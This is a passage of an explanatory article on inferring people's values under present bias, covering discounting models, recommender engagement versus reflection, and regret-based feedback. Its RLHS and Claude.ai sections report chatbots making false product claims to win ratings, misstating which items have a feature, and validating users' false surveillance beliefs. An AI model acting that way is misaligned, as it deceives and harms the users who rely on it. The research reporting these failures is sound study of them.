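Other records contain sequences of choices, each of which affects what the person can do later. For these records, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) also begins with a negative result. If the rewards can take any values, then for any beta and delta, some set of rewards will fit the choices.

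Researchers can make progress if they know of two situations in which an option has the same immediate reward but different consequences. For example, an evening of study may be equally tedious whether Maya's exam is next month or next year. If she studies more when the exam is close, the difference reflects how much weight she gives the future. With two such comparisons and at least three periods of data, only a limited number of combinations of beta and delta can fit her choices, and usually just one does. This assumes that the immediate reward really is the same, that Maya foresees her own bias, and that the researchers know the distribution of random influences on her choices.

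Even then, the two factors are hard to estimate separately. Abbring and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a million people who had a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 0.5. The estimates were scattered along the curve where beta times delta equals 0.4, the true product, so the product could be estimated much better than either factor.

The reason is that people weigh tomorrow against today by beta times delta, and delta matters separately only when they weigh later days against each other. Consider a second person with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 0.8, which also multiply to 0.4, so both people give tomorrow 40% of the weight of today. When they compare two consecutive future days, the first person gives the later day 50% of the weight of the earlier one, and the second gives it 80%. The first person is impatient about everything and will rarely drop a plan, while the second will make patient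 plans and often abandon them. An assistant that confuses the two would badly misjudge how far to rely on a person's Sunday plans.

### Learning rewards from a biased planner

Reward learning has a slightly different aim. The developer wants to know what Maya values, and her present bias matters mainly because it makes her values harder to infer. Standard methods treat any departure from the best plan as random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) offered an early alternative, a program that describes how a person with hyperbolic discounting and possibly false beliefs would plan. The system then considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and gives more weight to those who would have been likely to act as observed.

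In one test, a simulated person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the way to the cafe, they take a long route that avoids passing a donut shop. A model that includes present bias gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. A model without present bias inferred that the person prefers donuts and treated the detour as noise.

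A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than an even bet, and it depends on the model's prior probability of random behavior. When people saw a single trip without knowing what the traveler believed, they often suggested that the traveler hadn't realized a shop was closed, or liked one donut shop more than another. Their ratings and the model's both placed false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Evans and colleagues also tested the model against other people's guesses, which could be wrong in the same way.

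In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases and rewards to measure how much a good model of bias helps. A system that treated a biased person as noisy sometimes estimated the rewards less accurately than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. But a system that knew the bias sometimes learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whatever speed they prefer, but a shortsighted driver who likes to go fast starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. Knowing the type of bias, and only roughly its strength, was still better than assuming noise. However, the results on snacks and deadlines suggest that a developer often can't learn even the type of bias from behavior.

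Skalse and Abate show that knowing the person's discounting exactly would still not be enough. In the earlier example, Maya had a beta of 0.7, and a study session that cost her 6 and brought 8 the day after was worth −0.4 to her on the evening itself. Studying would also be worth −0.4 that evening under a different reward function, in which it costs 0.4 and brings no benefit. Both reward functions predict the same choices every evening, so observing more evenings could not distinguish them. But a system that plans for Maya without her present bias would recommend studying under the first reward function, where it is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and a video under the second, where studying is still worth −0.4.

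The general reason is that behavior shows only how much better one available option is than another. A learning system can therefore move reward from a later step to an earlier one without changing its predictions, if it discounts the amount as the person does. In the example, it replaces a benefit of 8 tomorrow with 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 tonight, which reduces tonight's cost from 6 to 0.4. Skalse and Abate prove that behavior leaves exactly this kind of shift undetermined for naive and sophisticated agents. Their proof covers tasks that end after a limited number of steps and agents who choose better options more often. The shift doesn't matter for a system that discounts as Maya does, because 5.6 tonight and 8 tomorrow are worth the same to her. They are not equivalent for a planner without present bias, so the shift can change which option it ranks best.

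This problem arises in nearly every environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next, whenever the system weighs the next step against the present one differently from the person. Every true reward function then has an alternative that produces identical behavior but a different best policy. Under this theorem, a system can still learn the right reward function. If a developer builds in the assumption that studying has later benefits, the system may well recommend the right thing, but because of that assumption rather than the data. The ambiguity matters when the developer wants to correct for Maya's bias, but not when the system only predicts or imitates what she does in the evenings.

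### Data that can tell the explanations apart

Maya's Sunday plans would separate these two reward functions, which observing more evenings can't do. Two days ahead, the session is worth 1.4 under the first, as before, and 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28 under the second, so the first predicts that she will usually plan to study and the second that she usually won't. Choices made in advance support a conclusion about weakness only if nothing relevant changes between the plan and the evening. Otherwise, Maya could be the consistent person who is often tired.

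A shorter gap makes that assumption more plausible. In the Kenyan experiment described earlier, present bias disappeared when people received the money at the end of the same business day. An assistant might therefore ask Maya at five o'clock what she wants to do at eight. At five she knows how her workday went, though not how she will feel after dinner. She also needs a reason to answer seriously, which experimenters usually provide by giving the advance choice some chance of being final. Someone who can freely change a plan may plan to study because studying is pleasant to imagine.

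Researchers can allow for new information by measuring each choice against something whose value stays the same. In Strack and Taubinsky's snack example, suppose people say how much money, payable later, they would give up to get the snack they prefer instead of the other. In advance, a person would give up $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy one 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. A consistent person's price in advance would equal their average price on the day, so the fall from $1 to $0.20 is evidence of inconsistency.

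Augenblick and Rabin used a similar method to estimate beta for unpleasant work. If Maya would accept $14, paid next month, to do an extra study session next Tuesday, and on Tuesdays themselves asks for $20 on average, her beta is 14/20, or 0.7. She may ask for $35 on a bad evening and $5 on a good one, since only the average matters. The method assumes that:

- next month's money is worth the same to her on good and bad evenings;
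- she values small sums in proportion to their size;
- she forecasts her evenings correctly on average.

The first assumption would fail for someone like the students in Halevy's experiment who may have been short of cash. Money isn't essential, and work due in a year's time could also serve as the measure, because Maya is unlikely to learn much about it between Sunday and Tuesday. Strack and Taubinsky also suggest that the value of money may vary less from day to day than the value of food or leisure, which could partly explain why some experiments find fewer reversals with money. (They show that data on whether people buy commitment devices do not solve the identification problem.)

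Prices also help with deadlines, but only if the analyst has many of them. Heidhues and Strack considered an analyst who also knows how much the person would pay each day to keep the task open. In their example, the true beta was 1, but five days of prices were consistent with any beta from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the analyst knew delta. Twenty days of prices determined beta precisely if the analyst knew delta, but a beta of 0.84 was still possible if they didn't.

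Another approach is to observe the information itself. Read and van Leeuwen found that hunger strongly affected which snack people chose. An assistant may know when Maya left work and whether a friend called, and could compare evenings that went as she expected with those that didn't. If she drops her plan equally often on both, weakness becomes more likely. This comparison is reliable only if the record includes everything that matters to her, and the record probably omits boredom or a headache.

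People can also say in advance how they will respond to news. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared investors' plans with their later decisions, using brokerage data and experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they sold winning investments early and chased their losses. The loss itself can't explain why they broke the plan, because the plan already covered it. Other news about the investment might explain it, at least outside the laboratory. Maya could likewise tell her assistant on Sunday what she wants to do if she gets home late on Tuesday.

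Observing Maya on more Tuesdays wouldn't separate bias from information, because Strack and Taubinsky's theorem already assumes that the researcher knows exactly how often the person makes each choice. Repetition does show whether she drops her plan every time, which a consistent person wouldn't do, and it supplies the average prices that the money method needs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that if a person chooses repeatedly from different sets of options, a researcher can test, without seeing any plans, whether any naive or sophisticated person could have made those choices. But all of these uses assume that the person's underlying preferences stay the same across occasions, and Maya's may not have, since fifty Tuesdays take almost a year and she changed jobs partway through.

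## Should reward be learned from what people do in the moment or from what they want on reflection?

Maya's record may never show why she watched a video on a Tuesday she had set aside for studying, but her video app still needs an objective that evening. It could learn one from what she does in the moment, such as her clicks and viewing time, or from what she wants on reflection, as shown by her plans, ratings and survey answers. Platforms have far more data on what people do in the moment, and using it is reasonable if people stay longer when they get more out of a visit.

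### When a longer visit is worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make people happy but which ends up making them worse off. Each user has two decision-makers, an impulsive System 1 that reacts only to the current item and a System 2 that looks ahead and weighs the value of the whole visit. Present bias is one possible source of the conflict between them, but the model doesn't depend on it.

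System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each video, system 1 responds first. With probability p the video appeals to it, and Maya goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", as with potato chips. System 2 gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough, and after each one it still wants more with probability q. For each video she watches, Maya also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

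A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, Maya wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, she has had enough but can't leave until a video fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

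System 2 doesn't open the app if the value would be negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so Maya wants to watch five videos on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

A platform that tried these feeds in turn would see her visits double in length before she suddenly quit. The feed with the longest visits is worth nothing to her, but the platform would choose it if it went by visit length.

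Visits can also get longer because the content is better. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, Maya again watches ten videos, but now the visit is worth 10. The platform can't distinguish this feed from the worthless one by the length of her visits.

Moreishness is not always bad, however. If the more moreish videos are also better, so that v is 2 + p, a visit is worth most (about 6.5) when p is about 0.55. A platform that maximized visit length would raise p to about 0.905, where Maya watches 14.5 videos and the value falls back to zero. Length can be a poor measure of value even without system 1, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Ten videos with a v of 1.3 are worth 3 to Maya, less than five videos with a v of 2.

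The effect of a design feature also depends on the feed. Suppose a tenth of the items are break reminders, which have no value or moreishness and leave Maya's interest unchanged. When p is 0.8, the reminders shorten the average visit from 9 items to about 8 and raise its value from 1 to 1.9. When p is 0, they lower the average visit's value from 5 to 4.4.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after their visits to find out which kind of feed a platform has. In the model, past a certain length, longer visits are worth more on average if q is greater than p, and less if p is greater than q. Surveys produce far less data than viewing logs, but a small sample could show whether the logs are a good guide to value.

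The model shows how engagement can mislead a platform, but it can't show that reflection deserves priority, because Kleinberg and colleagues define value from system 2's point of view at the outset. Someone who thinks Maya's tired evening self has a legitimate claim to another episode would calculate the value of the second phase differently.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item a person picks instead of how long they stay. This suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where people have consumed a post almost as soon as they see it. Each item has some enrichment, meaning what the person really wants to get from it, and some temptation, its immediate pull. Both vary from person to person. People choose the option with the highest choice score, and their ratings rise with a separate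 feedback score:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

feedback score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The method can separate enrichment from temptation because it assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something (f) than when they choose it (c), since rating usually involves more thought. If f and c were equal, ratings would add no information beyond the choices.

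Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, typical values in Anwar and colleagues' simulations. If a documentary has a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5 for Maya, its enrichment must be 8 and its temptation 2. If a crime episode has a choice score of 5.5 and a feedback score of 4.5, its enrichment must be 4 and its temptation 6. She picks the crime episode but rates the documentary higher.

Knowing that f is greater than c isn't enough to work out these numbers. If Maya's ratings depended on enrichment alone, the documentary's enrichment would be 6.5 instead of 8. The method therefore has to estimate c and f as well, and to do this it also assumes that a few features can describe everyone's tastes.

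Even with perfect estimates, it would be a mistake simply to recommend the most enriching item. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is almost four hours long, as their first DVD from Netflix, and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. What a person gets from a recommendation depends on whether they take it and what they would do otherwise. The best rule is to recommend the item with the highest

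P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × the average enrichment of what she does instead

The table shows how this works for Maya with two alternatives. One is an online casino, with an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 4.5. The other is her textbook, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3.

| The app recommends | Choice score | If the alternative is the casino | If the alternative is the textbook |
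|---|---|---|---|
| A documentary (enrichment 8) | 3.5 | She gambles: 0 | She watches: 8 |
| A crime episode (enrichment 4) | 5.5 | She watches: 4 | She watches: 4 |
| A dull clip (enrichment 2) | 2 | She gambles: 0 | She studies: 9 |

When the alternative is the casino, the app should recommend the crime episode, because the documentary wouldn't stop her from gambling. When the alternative is the textbook, the app should recommend the dull clip, which she will turn down to study. The documentary is the most enriching video but never the best recommendation. If the app doesn't know which alternative she has, it should recommend the crime episode when the chance that it is the casino is above 5/9, and the dull clip when that chance is lower.

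Anwar and colleagues proved that following this rule in each round is also best over many rounds, if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available. Their model also implies that adding a recommendation can harm the user. If the page shows the documentary and the app adds the crime episode, Maya switches to the episode and loses 4.

A real platform usually records that someone left but not what they did next. Anwar and colleagues therefore assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, that these scores are unrelated to enrichment, and that a survey can measure how enriching people's time off the platform is on average. The second assumption seems doubtful for people with self-control problems. Maya's casino is more tempting and less enriching than her textbook, and a single average would not show this.

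In a simulation, 1,000 users chose among recommended items and outside options for 50 rounds after a warm-up period. The method gave them more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate everything from past data. When the platform's items were more enriching than the outside options, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept users away from the less enriching options. Tempting recommendations did harm when the outside options were more enriching, because they kept users from those options.

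The method also did better than recommending by ratings or clicks in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw listed but passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation doesn't affect ratings, and treated their fitted model as the truth about each user. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether people behave that way.

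### Value or habit?

People rate only a small part of what they watch, so Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, looked for evidence of value in when people come back. They assume that a worthwhile session makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of a merely moreish one soon fades. In their model, a session raises the rate of new visits t days later by

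a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the effect of value. On average, the session directly prompts a₁ further visits through the first and a₂ through the second, and both numbers depend on what the person watched. Here β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade and are unrelated to present bias. The model assumes β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulsive pull fades faster.

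Suppose that β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. An evening of short clips has an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, and an evening with a documentary has the reverse. Each prompts half an extra visit on average, but at different times:

| Session | Extra visits per day, right afterwards | After one day | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Documentary | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, visit times can be used to separate the two effects if the effects fade at different rates and the sessions are varied enough. The platform's recommendations must also not depend on when the person visited before. This last condition is hard to meet in practice because a real recommender normally updates its recommendations after each visit.

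Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Recommending by estimated value gave the simulated user the most value possible in that setup, while recommending by engagement gave only about half as much, even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. But the method may need a lot of data. In one test, a single simulated user's record contained more than a million sessions, which would take about 560 years at five visits a day. They suggest pooling data from similar users, though this would bring back some of the problems of fitting one model to different people.

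A bigger concern is that habits can last as long as the effects of value. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

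The payments didn't make the content worse, yet they affected how much people used it weeks later. Heavy use now presumably also leads to more use later, whether or not it was worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count such a slow effect as value. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may keep returning to a platform that isn't meeting their goals, though they cite evidence that value and long-term retention usually go together. Allcott and colleagues also point out that a habit isn't necessarily harmful and can come from learning to get more out of something.

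The system in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) instead schedules suggested breaks to maximize the long-run rate of return visits. The breaks give people's interest time to recover. Saig and Rosenfeld call the result "sustainable habits". A break may be good for Maya, but the system would suggest one only if it predicted that she would then visit more often in the long run.

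Returning to something is better evidence of value when habit is an unlikely explanation, as when Maya comes back to a documentary series after a month away. Habit is a likely explanation if she opens the app as soon as she wakes up, and more than 70% of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they often or always check their phone on waking. People also stop returning to things that have worked. For example, Maya will have no more use for a good study app once she passes her exam.

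### What people chose, and what they did

Most of these models assume that what people want on reflection conflicts with what they choose in the moment. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for this conflict in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers listed films they wanted to see, kept up to three at home and paid no late fees. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

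To score the films, 145 volunteers rated a sample of them on how much people feel they should watch each one and how much people want to watch it. Milkman and colleagues used those ratings to predict scores for the whole catalog. The most extreme "should" film was an Oscar-winning war documentary from 1942. The model predicted that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

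Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other and could have had at home together. Customers returned the later rental first in 13.3% of pairs when the earlier one was more of a "should" film, and in 11.3% when it was more of a "want" film. This difference is small but in the expected direction. When the researchers analyzed customers separately, only 55% showed the expected pattern, compared with about half by chance alone.

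As with Maya's study plans, a consistent person could behave this way by waiting for an evening when they have the energy. Milkman and colleagues found that the extra time a customer kept "should" films shrank as that customer gained experience with the service. They take this as evidence that the delay was a mistake people learned to reduce. But customers may have learned to predict their own tastes rather than to resist temptation. In that case, the original list was the mistake, and a recommender should have given it less weight.

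Allcott and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they gave people a way to act on what they wanted. Another part of their experiment let participants set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of those with access used them, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both parts of the experiment and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of app use, or 48 minutes a day.

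That estimate depends on the model, and it is an average across participants who differed widely. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so just offering the tool would probably have had less effect. The experiment took place before short videos became common, and its participants were not representative of American adults.

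It is less clear that following their reflective preferences made people happier. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. The limits raised it by 0.04, which chance could explain. Neither the payments nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. In a 2025 study that Allcott and colleagues cite, people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved on a similar index by about 0.05. But quitting a platform also removes whatever its users value about it, so that study can't show what would happen if people kept using the platform and it ranked its content differently.

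Smitha Milli and colleagues tested such a change on Twitter, now X, by comparing recommendations based on engagement with ones based on users' stated preferences. According to Anwar and colleagues, users were more satisfied with the political tweets chosen by stated preference and felt fewer negative emotions. The engagement-based recommendations also contained more antisocial content. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of data lead to different feeds. However, people report satisfaction on reflection, so a feed built from their stated preferences has an advantage on that measure.

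### Can people's ideals be trusted?

What people say they want may be inaccurate too. Maya may give documentaries high ratings partly because she likes to think of herself as someone who enjoys them. Anwar and colleagues' method would make this error larger, because it attributes any gap between what she says and what she does to temptation. If she adds 2 points to the documentary's feedback score out of vanity, its estimated enrichment rises by 3, from 8 to 11, and its estimated temptation falls from 2 to 1.

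Forecasts are another source of error. The academic paper on the phone experiment, also called *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. This weakens the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that people know roughly what a visit will be worth. If Maya thinks the feed's moreishness is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she will open the app expecting a value of 1 and lose 4 on average. Her decision to open it would then be poor evidence that the visit is good for her, even though system 2 made it.

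But a person can misjudge what they will do without being wrong about what they want. If Maya plans to watch one episode and watches four, her forecast was wrong, but her wish to stop after one may have been sound. Her ideal is in doubt if she was wrong about the experience, for example if she expected to enjoy a documentary and found it dull. A rating given after watching avoids that mistake, though it may still be affected by how she wants to see herself. (Judgments made once the consequences are known are the subject of the next section.)

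Behavior can also test whether people mean what they say. It is easy to tell a survey that one uses a phone too much, but participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set limits that blocked their apps, and their use stayed lower for 12 weeks. Self-image might explain why someone sets a limit on the first day, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lasting reduction, especially since nobody was paying participants to keep the limits.

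Choices in the moment still contain information that reflection misses. On Sunday, Maya may forget how tired she is after work, but her choice of an easy video on Tuesday partly reflects that tiredness. A recommender also needs her choices to predict which suggestions she will accept. It seems best to use her reflective answers as the main evidence of what to aim for, and her choices mainly to predict what she will do. If a small survey shows that the two usually agree for some kind of content, the developer can safely learn the reward for that content from the much larger record of behavior.

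Anwar and colleagues describe the decision as a choice of which self to serve, and suggest that platforms could let users choose between the paper's recommender and one based on engagement. They expect users to pick the paper's recommender every time, because the self making the choice would want help reaching its goals. Maya may do so if the app asks when she signs up, but she may well pick the engagement-based one if it asks at ten at night, halfway through a crime series.

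## Does later regret show what a person really wanted?

On many Wednesday mornings, Maya tells her assistant that she should have studied the night before. By then she knows how the evening turned out and is no longer tired or tempted, so a developer might treat the remark as a correction and relabel her choice to watch a video on Tuesday as a choice to study. Whether that is right depends on what she regrets.

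### Bad luck, a bad choice or a new taste

Suppose that in June Maya watches a crime series instead of revising a chapter for her exam, and later says that she shouldn't have. She may have been unlucky, if the chapter comes up in only one exam in twenty and it came up in hers. She may have chosen badly, if she knew the chapter was likely to come up and thought even then that she had better reason to study. Or her taste may have changed, so that by December she prefers documentaries and the crime series seems like a waste of an evening.

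In a reward model, Maya's choice in June counts as evidence that the video was worth more to her that evening than studying. The developer learned the wrong reward only if she made a bad choice, one that went against her own judgment. If she was unlucky, the inference was right, because she preferred the video even with a one-in-twenty risk. If her taste changed, the reward was right for June, and her remark is evidence about her taste in December.

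Suppose Maya can spend each Friday at an open-mic comedy night or at home. An excellent show is worth 12 to her, a dull one 2, and a night at home 5. If 40% of shows are excellent and the rest are dull, going out is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 on average, so she is right to go every week, even though she will wish she had stayed at home after 60% of the shows. That regret comes from bad luck, but it can still improve a system's forecasts.

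A developer who relabeled every choice Maya regretted would conclude that she prefers staying at home 60% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit would give home an advantage of 0.41. But her regrets reflect how often the comedy is dull. If she began to regret 80% of the shows, going out would be worth only 4 on average and the system should stop suggesting it, although an excellent show would still be worth 12 to her. To learn this, the system has to score outcomes, such as a dull show, and predict separately how likely each one is, because a single score for "comedy night" would mix up how much she likes comedy with how often the shows are dull.

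People also say they regret things they would do again. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) distinguishes wishing overall that one had acted differently from only regretting something bad about what one did. If Maya is sorry that she missed a friend's call but would still choose to study, her regret shows that the call mattered to her, but it gives the developer no reason to relabel her choice.

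An assistant could ask Maya whether she would choose the same way again, knowing only what she knew then. However, outcome bias may affect her answer. After a dull show, she may sincerely say that going was a bad choice, even if it was a good one given what she knew. Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, describe the bias as judging wise decisions harshly when they turn out badly and unwise decisions favorably when they turn out well. Baron and Hershey's original 1988 experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) replicated the effect with 692.

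Asking Maya beforehand may not avoid the problem. Lewis and Simmons found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and they suggest that people apply the same bias when they look ahead. It seems better to check what she says about evenings that turned out well. If she regrets watching videos even when her exam goes fine, bad luck can't be the reason.

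### Showing people the consequences before they rate

Developers can't wait years to find out whether people regret taking an assistant's advice, so *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens after people take it. The method addresses a weakness of ordinary RLHF. People usually rate advice before they have acted on it, so their rating depends on how well they expect things to go, and an assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

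RLHS adds a step before the rating. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates the outcome, for example whether the television has the feature the user needed. An evaluator compares two conversations, each shown with its outcome, and picks the better one. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

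Liang and colleagues tried this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, a customer who needs one particular feature chooses one of three options or none. The chatbot can see the features and prices, but the customer has to ask about the features. For the main results, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

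The score, called true utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy something without the required feature. For any other purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Two sets have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that a third set, at $1,010, is also 8K, although its listing gives no resolution, and the customer buys it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommends the $1,438 set.

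In the shopping task, a small model was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings. Average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. When the model was trained on ratings given with hindsight instead, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, and each went through one shopping scenario with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

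| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a developer couldn't have used them to tell which chatbot gave better advice. But the study provides little evidence about whether regret reveals what people want, because the researchers told the participants what to want. Someone who returned a television after learning that it wasn't 8K had wanted 8K from the start, and had chosen sensibly given what the chatbot said. Their regret should count against the advice, but it is no reason to change the system's estimate of how much they value 8K. The study also took only about five minutes, so people had little time to forget the experience or develop new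 tastes.

Liang and colleagues point out that developers can keep the chatbot's replies out of the world model's input, so the chatbot can't make the simulated outcome look better by exaggerating, even if the simulation is inaccurate. When they replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

But the chatbot can still learn the wrong thing from an error it can't exploit. If the world model overestimates how often Maya's certificate leads to promotion, evaluators will approve of advice to study for it, and the chatbot will learn to give that advice. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television is 8K than how Maya will feel about a career in accounting.

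A simulation can also stop too soon. If it covers N steps, the value it leaves out can change a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is an exponential discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, a whole future is worth at most 10. Stopping after ten steps can change the comparison by as much as 3.1, and stopping after fifty by only 0.05. A simulation that ended with Maya's first month of studying would include most of the effort and none of the career.

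One failure reported in the paper shows a more basic limit: people can miss a mistake when they don't know about the alternative. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. That model did have the racks, so the customer found nothing to regret, despite paying $180 too much. In this version of the training, evaluators saw the outcome only for the item the customer bought. The researchers also tested a version that gave evaluators full information, but people rarely have that. Maya, for example, knows how her Tuesday evening went but can only guess how the evening she gave up would have gone.

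### What people tell an assistant afterwards

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations, checking, among other things, for signs that the assistant had led people to act against their own values or adopt false beliefs.

Signs of people acting against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations (about 270), and signs of people adopting false beliefs appeared in 0.048% (about 720). In one group of about 50 cases, the assistant had drafted or coached messages that users sent to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. These users often expressed regret immediately. They felt that the messages didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. In another group of about 50, the assistant had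 validated beliefs such as being under coordinated surveillance. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the beliefs they had acted on and expressed no regret.

These figures don't show that people regret messages more often than false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of their main signs that someone had acted against their values, so a person who sent a drafted message, hated the result and never mentioned it wouldn't be counted in the first figure. They counted acting on a false belief as a sign of that belief, whether or not the person regretted it.

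The regretted messages look more like bad choices than bad luck, because users complained that the words weren't their own. But many led to rejection or made a conflict worse, so outcome bias may have made the decision to send them seem worse than it was. Regret felt before any reply arrived would be stronger evidence of a bad choice.

The findings on approval ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but substantially below average when they had acted against their values.

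This suggests that ratings can reveal harm but can miss it when people don't notice it. It doesn't show that users would have preferred a misleading reply to an honest one, because they rated whole conversations and never saw the alternative. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from other users.

Silence is even weaker evidence than a rating. Suppose 10% of people who send a drafted message later regret it, and 5% of those return to the same conversation to say so. If a person doesn't return, the chance that they regret the message falls only from 10% to 9.5%. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they would also miss regret expressed in a new one. They say their rates are probably a lower bound.

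They suggest that assistants check in with people periodically. In the same example, if an assistant asked everyone a week later and 80% of those with regrets admitted them, about 2% of the people who reported no regret would be hiding it. Asking works much less well for false beliefs, because someone who still thinks they are under surveillance will honestly answer that they did the right thing.

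### Remembering an evening and living through it

Even an honest, well-informed person may misremember how an experience felt. Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, the sum of how good or bad each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole experience seems afterwards.

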